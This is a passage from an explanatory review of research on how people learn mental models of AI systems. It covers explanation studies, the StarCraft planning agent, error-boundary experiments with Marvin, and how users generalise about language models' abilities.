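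People tend to accept evidence that supports what they already believe and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of a program that predicted when office workers would be available, in which users often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the mental model they already had. The lawyer Steven Schwartz gave a similar account of his search for the court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

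Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured this bias in two experiments. In the first, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with borrowers described only by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. They decided alone at first, then with an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay, and then alone again. One group saw only the AI's predictions, while the other also saw how much each trait had contributed to them, as calculated by LIME.

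At first, participants gave most weight to how agreeable a borrower was. The explanations showed that this hardly affected the AI's predictions, and participants who saw them relied on it less. But once the AI was gone, they went back to relying on it. The explanations also showed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, which participants already believed. They gave this trait more weight both while they had the explanations and afterwards. They came to give it too much weight, often refusing to invest with very competitive borrowers even when the AI predicted repayment. In the last round, participants who had seen explanations made the more profitable decision 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for those who had seen only predictions.

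In the second experiment, 153 property experts estimated how much features such as a balcony added to the price of a German flat. Those who saw SHAP explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. An explanation had about 50 per cent more influence if it agreed with the expert on whether the feature raised or lowered the price. Agreement made no significant difference for beliefs the experts held with little confidence, so the bias seems to have come from beliefs they were surer of.

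Bauer and colleagues measured what people believed about borrowers and flats, not about the AI, so their results bear only indirectly on mental models of AI. A user has probably thought much more about flat prices than about how a program estimates them, and may give up a belief about the program more easily. The first experiment suggests that researchers should test people after removing the explanations, because participants who followed an explanation while it was on the screen might otherwise have seemed to have learned from it.

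### How truthful and how complete an explanation should be

In a study of a program that recommended songs, Kulesza and colleagues questioned the seemingly sensible idea that people with limited time and attention should be given simple explanations. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthful each part is) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). An explanation can be true but leave out most of the system, or cover all of it in a simplified and partly false way.

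The program found listeners with tastes similar to the participant's and collected the artists they played most. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists, based on features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the program had chosen it. They were divided into four groups, each with different explanations on paper.

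| Soundness | Completeness | What explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | One rule about a single feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most truthful and complete explanations, although the researchers had expected these to overload people and medium explanations to work best. Most people with medium explanations scored near the bottom. Participants with truthful but incomplete explanations also did badly. Those with complete but oversimplified explanations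 had the second-highest average score but trusted their explanations least. One of them could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Their study's groups of four or five people were too small to establish this, and the researchers treated the study as qualitative. The results also give some support to the opacity view, because the people who received the fullest explanation of the program understood it best.

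But even with full disclosure, participants made mistakes that are hard to blame on the program. The best score was 8.4, and every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. All four groups had a sheet that listed every feature the program used. One woman who had already read the sheet several times asked whether the program used the lyrics, and she had to read it again before deciding that it probably did not. Lyrics matter to people when they choose music, so she may have been using herself as the model for the program, as in Yang and colleagues' theory.

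Participants also paid more attention to the sheets about particular songs than to the flow chart. Few people used the flow chart, but half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a better rate than for any other sheet. It may have been easy to ignore because it stayed the same, while the song sheets changed with each recommendation. Designers therefore have to get people to use the right information as well as supply it. One method Kulesza and colleagues mention is to replace long texts with short explanations and exercises. In an earlier study by Rosson and colleagues, this approach helped programmers understand Smalltalk programs up to a hundred times faster than traditional teaching.

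### After-Action Review for AI

The Oregon State team came to a similar view after watching people use its explanations. Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants had to work out how to study the AI while trying to understand it. The team therefore gave them a method, After-Action Review for AI, adapted from a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises and operations.

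The team used the procedure with a game made in StarCraft II, in which two AI players fight each other and choose what to buy every 30 seconds. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the game to the user.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The user says what should happen next, before seeing the agent's decision or any explanation of it.
4. The user watches and describes what actually happened.
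5. The user studies the explanation and says why it happened.
6. The user records what there is to learn from this decision.
7. After the last decision, the user records what he has learned about the agent as a whole.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision or group of decisions. Suppose a user predicts that the agent will strengthen its weak upper flank, but it spends everything on the lower one. Because he committed to a prediction that failed, he has a specific question to take to the explanation. Someone who only watched might have decided afterwards that the purchase looked reasonable. Writing down the reason also makes him explain the agent's behaviour to himself, which education researchers have found to be an effective way to learn. It may also expose gaps in his understanding, as it did for the moderated participants in Chromik and colleagues' study.

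In early trials, the team put the questions on index cards and asked them after every third decision. People mostly talked about what the agent could do when asked what should happen next, and about how to get a different result when asked what they would change. These answers are roughly what one would expect from the wording, so they show that people engaged with the questions but give little evidence of whether they understood the agent better.

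The team then ran a controlled test with people who knew this kind of game but had no background in AI. Everyone had the same explanations and was asked to find faults in the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review procedure. The team had identified ten naturally occurring faults and planted none. People who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for those who did not (p < 0.0001).

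Because more reports would mean little if most were false alarms, the team measured both recall, the share of the ten known faults that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that described a real fault. For example, a user whose six reports included two of the known faults would have 20 per cent recall and 33 per cent precision, while one whose 13 reports included six would have 60 per cent recall and 46 per cent precision. Merely reporting more often would probably raise recall but not precision. In the actual test, people who followed the procedure did significantly better on both measures.

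This is the best evidence that the difficulty lies partly in how people learn. The agent was equally coherent and equally opaque for both groups, yet one group found more of its faults. Blaming only the AI or only its explanations leaves unexplained why the procedure made such a difference. The results also fit what Druce and colleagues saw when they guided people through explanations and had them reflect on what they read.

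Dodge and colleagues did not study the effect of predicting first separately from the rest of the procedure, so it is unclear which part helped. The procedure also gave people more chances to comment, and the early trials included a question about how they would improve the agent's decisions, which practically invites criticism. If the final version kept a similar question, some of the benefit may have come from repeatedly asking people for faults.

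The AI's own nature may still matter. The team built this agent to plan with a model of its environment because they suspected that agents without such a model were harder to understand, but they did not test an agent of that kind. The procedure might work equally well with both kinds, or it might depend on the agent having plans that a user can inspect. Finding out would require testing both kinds of agent with and without the procedure.

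In the preprint *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues conclude that explaining an AI is a kind of education. They point out that teachers choose a test to suit what they want pupils to learn, and recommend that researchers do the same. The test of the review procedure suited the goal of finding faults, which is useful to someone who has to decide when to rely on an agent. But a user could correctly report five bad purchases in five different rounds without realising that the agent made them all for the same reason. That user would score well for precision but would not have a coherent mental model of the agent, and might still be surprised by its sixth bad purchase.

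## Explaining an agent that plans with a model of its world

The Oregon State team built its StarCraft II agent, which plans by predicting how a game will develop, to follow up the incoherence hypothesis. Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of explaining this agent to users. Their study seems to be the only one so far to follow up the hypothesis, but all its participants watched the same agent.

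### How the agent chooses a move

The agent plays a game called Tug of War. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players can buy buildings in one lane, and each building then produces one fighting unit per round. The units march towards the enemy base by themselves and fight whatever they meet. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If no base has been destroyed after 40 rounds, the player whose base has the least health loses.

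A player may have tens of thousands of possible purchases, too many to examine one by one. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent narrows them down and looks ahead:

1. A neural network ranks the possible purchases. The agent keeps 20 of its own and ten of its opponent's.
2. For each of the 200 combinations, a second network predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later.
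3. From each predicted state, the agent repeats the process with five purchases of its own and three of its opponent's. This produces 3,000 predicted states a minute ahead.
4. A value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of those states.
5. The agent works back from these estimates to the current round. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the purchase that is worst for the agent, and picks the option with the best worst case.

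The table shows the last step with invented numbers and a single round. Each figure is the agent's estimated chance of winning, in per cent.

| Agent buys | Opponent buys marines | Opponent buys immortals | Opponent buys banelings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 60 | 85 | 45 | 45 |
| Immortals | 50 | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Banelings | 75 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

The agent buys immortals because they give it at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. Marines give it a slightly higher chance on average but do badly against banelings.

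### Two versions of the explanation

The search produces a tree of possible futures, and the researchers showed users part of it. The current state of the game was at the top, and the agent's five best purchases were below it, each with the opponent's most effective reply and the state the agent predicted would follow. The tree continued for a second round. Bars showed how likely the agent estimated each outcome to be, such as winning by destroying the top base. Users could add more purchases or open up the futures that followed from them.

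A second group saw the same tree with everything below the agent's own purchases removed. In the invented example, these users would see that immortals scored 50, marines 45 and banelings 40, but not the figures behind those scores. Dodge and colleagues called this the model-free explanation because it is all that an agent without a model could provide.

Twenty-two students who knew this kind of game but had not studied AI took part, with 11 in each group. They followed the team's review procedure for seven decisions from a game the agent won and had two minutes to study each explanation. The researchers then counted the statements in the students' written answers that were about the agent's reasoning and clearly drew on the explanation.

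| Type of statement | Full tree | Cut-off tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reports what the explanation showed | 23 | 7 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion about the agent or judges the explanation | 16 | 9 |
| Bug report: points out a flaw in the reasoning or finds the explanation confusing | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |
| People who made at least one statement | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

Dodge and colleagues found these results encouraging but did not test them statistically because the study was small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.06 for the difference in the last row, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

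The two groups also wrote different kinds of bug reports. In all four reports from the group with the cut-off tree, users disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had left money unspent. Some people with the full tree also checked the agent's predictions against what happened next. One wrote that only two immortals had appeared and that the "prediction of marines was wrong". Another noticed that the agent kept preparing for an attack in the bottom lane while the opponent attacked in the top one. An explanation that contains predictions gives users a way to prove it wrong, which the cut-off tree did not offer.

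Fifteen participants also filled in a workload questionnaire. Those with the cut-off tree gave higher median ratings for mental demand (14.5 vs. 11 for the full tree) and effort (15.5 vs. 13), even though they had less to study, but they reported less frustration (3 vs. 9). With so few answers, any of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### The same agent in both groups

Dodge and colleagues used one agent so that both groups would see the same moves. Two agents trained separately would have made different choices, so a difference in the results could have come from either the explanations or the moves. Since the agent had a model of its environment in both groups, having a model cannot explain why one group wrote more than the other. The difference fits the opacity view better, since the group that saw more of the agent's workings had more to say about them.

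Some of the difference may be due to the size of the explanation. Observations account for 16 of the 28 extra statements, and people have more to report when the tree is bigger. Five people in each group also enlarged their trees. Counting five items for each future they opened, the five with the full version added a total of 318 items, compared with 155 for the five with the cut-off version.

The researchers also counted statements without checking whether they were true. Their example of an inference, a participant's remark that the AI was thinking about how to win "in the shortest number of rounds", is probably false. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, and according to Lam and colleagues, its training rewarded winning but gave no extra reward for winning quickly. In an earlier trial with 11 people, several were sure they could see a long-term plan in the tree, although the agent did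 not look far enough ahead for the tree to show one. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows "little to nothing" about whether participants' mental models were accurate or useful.

### A model that broke the rules of the game

The agent's model was not very coherent either. Lam and colleagues had five of the system's developers and designers spend about four hours looking for flaws in its trees from games it had lost. They found the agent sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules do not allow. It predicted enemy immortals when the opponent had no building to produce them. In one tree, the number of marines in the bottom lane depended on what the players bought in the top lane, although purchases in one lane cannot affect the other. The agent also predicted that it would lose a base but still have some chance of winning in a following round,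 which could never take place.

The team wrote a script to find out how common the first error was. The script searched six lost games, and in four of them the agent had predicted that a base's health would rise at the decision just before it lost. Lam and colleagues suspected that the agent had seen too few examples, because it usually won and its bases were rarely close to destruction late in training.

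An agent's model of its environment can therefore be inconsistent. Even if Dodge and colleagues had compared this agent with a model-free one, they would not have been comparing a coherent AI with an incoherent one. The errors also weaken the strict version of the hypothesis, because people could describe most of them in a sentence each and so learn to expect them.

Participants wanted to know where the agent's percentages came from, but the tree could not show this because the estimates at its ends came from a neural network. The agent had learned these estimates through model-free reinforcement learning, so even this planning agent relied on the kind of estimate the team had hoped to avoid.

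### Later studies

Since then, the clearest gains from explaining other planning agents to people have come from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Its agents had learned to make coffee in a simulated world, using recipes with ingredients such as lava. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or became inefficient. All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. Beside each snapshot, one group also saw a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to do the right thing. These pictures came from a model that works backwards from a later state to an earlier one.

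Participants chose the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others, and reported a lower workload. But they could have answered correctly by spotting the difference between two pictures, without learning how the agent would behave in another kitchen. Both groups also watched the same agents, as in the Oregon State study. The researchers had trained these agents to be brittle, so the results show that people can diagnose such an agent's failures if they can see what it was trained to expect.

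Other work on planning agents has also compared explanations instead of agents. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains a program that assigns passengers to vehicles by searching through possible future routes. The explanations answer questions such as why a passenger had not gone to another vehicle. In a survey, 82 people said they understood these explanations better than two alternatives. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a preliminary system that lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model finds the relevant part of the search tree, and the system extends the tree if it does not contain enough evidence. This might have helped the Tug of War participants who wanted to see options that the display left out, such as the agent's worst one.

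Studies of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, come closer to varying the agent itself. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play with an agent that followed hand-written rules and with one trained by reinforcement learning. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable. This fits the idea that agents that follow short rules are easier to understand. However, people may also call a partner unpredictable because they dislike how it plays. The participants also received no explanations.

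A larger study of 241 people makes it harder to blame learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) included several learned agents that scored about as well as the best rule-based one when playing with copies of themselves, and people rated some of them among the best partners. These agents had learned to base their moves on the state of the game rather than on private conventions that a human partner would not know. The study measured people's opinions of their partners, so it cannot show whether they understood the agents they liked.

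### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

A decisive experiment would need two agents that play equally well but differ in coherence. Both could be versions of the Tug of War agent. Researchers could train one version's predictive model thoroughly and the other's on fewer examples, then use scripts like Lam and colleagues' to count how often each version's predictions break the rules. They could adjust other parts of the agents until both won equally often against the same opponents. Because both versions would plan with trees, their explanations could have the same layout and number of items. It would be best to train several agents of each kind, in case one pair differs in some other way.

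Half the participants would watch a coherent agent and half an incoherent one, and half of each group would see explanations. Everyone would then predict the agent's moves in new situations with no explanation on screen. *RACCER* (2023) shows that this kind of test is practical. Its participants studied examples of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its actions, and those shown the paper's own explanations were right 76 per cent of the time.

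The researchers would also have to allow for what people expect before they see the agent. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 people watched someone take the same route home either two or eight times. When a shortcut opened, 94 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second expected the person to take it. People may therefore expect an AI to plan too. A model-free agent that had learned only the old route would keep to it, and most people would be wrong about its next move even though it followed a very simple rule. Asking participants to predict the agent's behaviour before they watched it would show how much of their later success came from such expectations.

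This experiment would need many more than 22 people. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and explanations improve predictions by ten points more for the coherent agents than for the incoherent ones, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 71 people in each of the four groups, or 284 in all. Finding the difference would support the hypothesis. If people predicted the coherent agents better by the same amount with or without explanations, coherence would make an agent easier to learn by watching but would not account for the failure of explanations. If they predicted both kinds equally well, the researchers would have good reason to look for the problem in the explanations or in how people learn from them.

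## Whether regular errors make an AI easier to learn

Nobody seems to have compared how well people understand coherent and incoherent planning agents. But *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a simpler experiment, which varied how regular an AI's mistakes were. If "coherent" means that a short rule captures how the system behaves, this experiment tests the second premise of the incoherence hypothesis, that users need a coherent system to form a coherent mental model.

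### An AI whose mistakes follow a rule

Bansal and colleagues studied one part of a user's mental model, the AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. A doctor who knows that a program misjudges older patients with high blood pressure can overrule it for those patients and trust it for the rest.

The participants, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, played a game set on an assembly line. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes came past, and a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Participants could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for computing. Someone who accepted everything would therefore break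 even if Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time.

Participants saw the result after each choice. The researchers had generated the correct labels at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After a costly mistake, one participant learned to override it on small red circles. This rule was correct but too narrow, and she kept losing money on small blue ones. She later learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally realised that colour did not matter. She made far fewer mistakes after about round 45.

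The researchers then changed the rule in several ways.

| What they changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate groups of errors | Red squares, or red squares and small circles | People earned less with two groups |
| Number of features each object had | Shape and colour, or several more | People generally earned less with more features |
| Number of conditions defining one group | Red objects, or small red squares | People earned more with more conditions |
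| Errors on only some objects in the group | Wrong about 85 or 70 per cent of them, and never about others | People still learned, but with more difficulty |
| Errors inside and outside the group | Wrong about 85 per cent of the group and 15 per cent of the rest | People hardly improved |

The third result shows that a longer rule isn't always harder to use. Bansal and colleagues explain that extra conditions make the errors more specific. If Marvin fails only on small red squares, a user can safely trust it on more kinds of object.

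The last two rows show that participants did much better when the AI was reliable somewhere. The share who chose the best action eventually rose to 100 per cent when Marvin never failed outside the group, but stayed close to 50 per cent when it failed both inside and outside. However, participants also had less reason to learn the last rule. Someone who knew it perfectly would gain an average of only 1 cent by accepting a recommendation outside the group (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. A cautious person might therefore have computed most of the answers themselves.

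The results also probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and left out the worst-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed. The experiment supports the idea that regular behaviour is easier to learn from experience, but it cannot show whether irregular behaviour is why explanations fail, because Marvin gave no explanations.

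### What a pattern is worth

Suppose two AIs are each right about 80 of 100 objects. One is wrong about all 20 red squares, and the other is wrong about 20 objects at random. With Marvin's payoffs, a user who accepts every recommendation earns nothing from either. A user who learns the first AI's pattern accepts the 80 correct recommendations, computes the answers for the red squares, and earns $3.20. The second AI's errors have no pattern to learn, so even a user who knows its exact error rate can expect to earn nothing.

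The same calculation gives these results for other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy of the AI | User accepts everything | Best expected result with random errors | Best result when all errors are red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −$2.00 | $0.00 | $2.80 |
| 80% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $3.20 |
| 90% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.60 |

The AI with regular errors and 70 per cent accuracy is worth more to a user who knows the pattern than the AI with random errors and 90 per cent accuracy. The random AI would need to be 94 per cent accurate to match it. But learning the pattern costs the user money. If a user of the regular AI with 80 per cent accuracy accepts five red squares before noticing the pattern, his earnings fall from $3.20 to $2.40.

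As with the tank agent, a user can still form a coherent mental model of the random AI by predicting less, for example only that it is wrong one time in five and nobody can tell when. Such a belief can even be useful, because if the AI is only 70 per cent accurate, a user who knows this can save $2.00 by computing every answer himself.

An AI's errors also have to stay consistent over time. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work on software updates, which found that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if it introduces errors where users have learned to trust it. Suppose an update corrects the red squares but makes the AI wrong about ten blue circles, raising its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. If a user goes on computing the red squares and accepting everything else, his earnings fall from $3.20 to $1.20. The errors in each version follow a very simple rule, but his mental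 model still describes the old version.

### Predicting an image classifier

The researchers gave Marvin errors that followed a pattern a person could describe. A trained classifier's errors may follow no pattern, or one that people cannot see. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether untrained people could learn to predict a real classifier through practice and feedback.

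The classifier labeled pictures as about baseball or not, and most of the pictures that weren't about baseball showed other sports. Each of 149 participants saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each one, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what that answer was. In every block, the classifier was right about 14 pictures and wrong about six, so anyone who always expected it to be right would score 14 out of 20.

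Half the experiment's conditions added information in the second and third blocks. One of these groups saw each picture alongside the four that the classifier treated as most similar to it. The figures are average scores out of 20.

| Block | Picture alone | Picture with similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nobody saw similar pictures) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

On average, people who saw only the pictures never reached 14, the score they would have got by ignoring the feedback and assuming that the classifier was always right. Someone who knew that it failed 30 per cent of the time, but guessed at random which pictures it would fail on, would score 11.6 on average. By that standard, participants had learned a little about where it failed, though one participant in the 2022 study wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my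 confusion". In an earlier study, the same research group had found no improvement with practice.

The test was harder than ordinary use because the researchers chose pictures to include more errors, whereas the classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time on its full collection. Sixty pictures also gave participants little chance to test their ideas. Some of the better participants did find useful clues, for example that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

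What Bansal and colleagues call representation mismatch may explain the low scores. If an AI uses features that the user cannot see, cases that differ for the AI may look identical to the user, and its errors will seem random even if they follow a rule. The baseball classifier represented each picture with 4,096 numbers that people could not interpret. Seeing similar pictures gave users a rough idea of what those numbers captured, and by the last block these users scored significantly higher than the other group (p < 0.0001).

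But they may not have understood the classifier much better. They did well when most of the similar pictures belonged to the category the classifier chose and worse otherwise, so many of them may have just picked the majority category. Seeing the similar pictures also lowered their own accuracy at identifying pictures, from 98.9 per cent in the first block to about 93 per cent.

### From one answer to another

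Users of a language model face a broader problem because they can ask it almost anything. They have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question, the model's answer, and a second question. Its output is the person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

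To measure it, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey did not name any model. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

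People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT, a language model, learned to predict from the questions whether people would revise their beliefs. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

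Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with what eight language models could actually do. They scored each expectation as follows:

Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the expected chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. With an expectation of 0.8, the score is 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.2α if it is wrong. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is above α ÷ (1 + α). An α of 1 suits someone who needs to be 50 per cent sure, and an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure because mistakes have serious consequences.

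| Language model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), the weakest at 50% | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of eight models for a user who needed to be 50 per cent sure, and worst for one who needed to be 99 per cent sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models after seeing a few answers. In their example of how this could happen, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. A user might give the first model only arithmetic, and it would make no mistakes. The same user might trust the second with all mathematics, and it would fail at single-variable calculus, although it can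 do everything the first can.

The evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is weak. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those answers. People would therefore have been about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4 on questions it got wrong, compared with 61 per cent for Alpaca. This tiny difference comes from 500 pairs of questions, and the results table gives no margins of error. The score also leaves out how many mistakes each model makes. If users relied on 61 per cent of one model's 40 wrong answers and 62 per cent of another's 20, the second would have the worse score but would mislead them about half as often.

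The study shows more convincingly how irregular a language model can look to a user. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about where one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

Some of the mismatch comes from people's assumptions about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't, and do not fully learn its particular strengths and weaknesses. People also assume that an AI will choose much as humans do, as *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found with GPT-4o.

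### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated Vafa and colleagues' study with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), examined whether it matters if an AI fails on tasks people find easy. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

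The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the AI fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to errors depend on whether the pattern matches what they expected and how clearly they can see it. Calculators are nothing like a person, but people rely on them because their strengths and limits are clear. In the experiment, both error patterns were probably easy to see.

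The average bids cannot show whether participants learned the patterns, because someone who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for hard ones, which could have left the average unchanged. The study also had no group that saw random errors. The researchers propose adding one, and expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected pattern. In July 2026, the conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

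*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how regular the errors of newer models are, but did not test users. It gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided their error into bias, which stays the same each time, and variance, which changes. If the right answer is 10 and a model answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is 12. The squared bias and the variance are both 4, so half the error is random. The study tested reasoning models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer these models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger models made fewer errors, but the random share did not reliably fall and sometimes rose on hard tasks.

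Users cannot predict the random part of a model's errors from the question alone, so the result gives some support to the incoherence hypothesis for long tasks. But even when little of the error is random, there may be no pattern that people could learn. A model might give the same wrong answer to a question every time, even if the questions it gets wrong have nothing in common.

Researchers often call the uneven abilities of modern AI "jagged", which can make them sound more disorderly than they are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a visual puzzle test. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average on these tests. The gap between the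 scores shrank, so the newer model was less jagged by this measure, though two tests only illustrate the method. A calculator would be extremely jagged, yet people easily learn what it can do. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing measured jaggedness with the jaggedness users perceive, which would help show whether users have learned where a model fails.

### Regular behaviour and orderly internals

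A system's behaviour can be regular while its internal workings are a mess, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Orderly inside | Disordered inside |
|---|---|---|
| Regular behaviour | A thermostat | A payroll program with thirty years of clumsy patches that still pays everyone correctly |
| Irregular behaviour | A random number generator that runs a short, fixed program | The Amidar agent on an altered board |

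Marvin is the clearest evidence that regular behaviour alone matters to users. It had no internal model of the objects, because the researchers' formula decided when it would be wrong. Participants still formed accurate mental models of its errors when the formula was simple, and struggled when the formula made the errors less consistent. Users can therefore learn when an AI fails even if it has no coherent internal model.

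An AI can also be hard to learn even if its inner workings are orderly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes an imaginary AI that has the correct answers at scattered points and fills the gaps between them as well as possible. Its answers are good near those points and poor in the middle of a wide gap. Users who cannot see the points know only how good the AI is on average. They will also get worse answers than they might expect from the average gap, because more questions fall in wide gaps. If one gap is 1 unit long and another is 9, the average is 5, but nine out of ten questions will fall in the longer gap. More known points would make the AI better overall, but its reliability would still be uneven.

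This user has the same difficulty as the people who tried to predict the baseball classifier. Users benefit when an AI's behaviour is regular in terms of features they can see. Hidden features can make an orderly AI look erratic, so the incoherence hypothesis and the opacity view overlap. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, recommend working on both the user's and the AI's side of this mismatch. Bansal and colleagues favour taking users into account when choosing the AI, and would sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in return for errors that are easier to learn.

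A system's internals matter to users mainly because they affect whether its behaviour stays regular in new situations. Someone who watched the Amidar agent only in ordinary games would have had no warning that it would fail on an altered board. This is one reason researchers try to measure what language models represent internally.

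## How coherent large language models are

The incoherence hypothesis also depends on its first premise, that the AI lacks a coherent model. For a language model, this could mean that it represents the world inconsistently, like a map with impossible streets, that its answers contradict one another, or that its network handles the same fact in several unconnected places. Each problem can occur without the others. A network with such a map may give the same wrong directions every time, and two unconnected mechanisms may always agree. Users see only the answers, so they cannot easily tell which problem they have encountered.

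### Good directions and an impossible map

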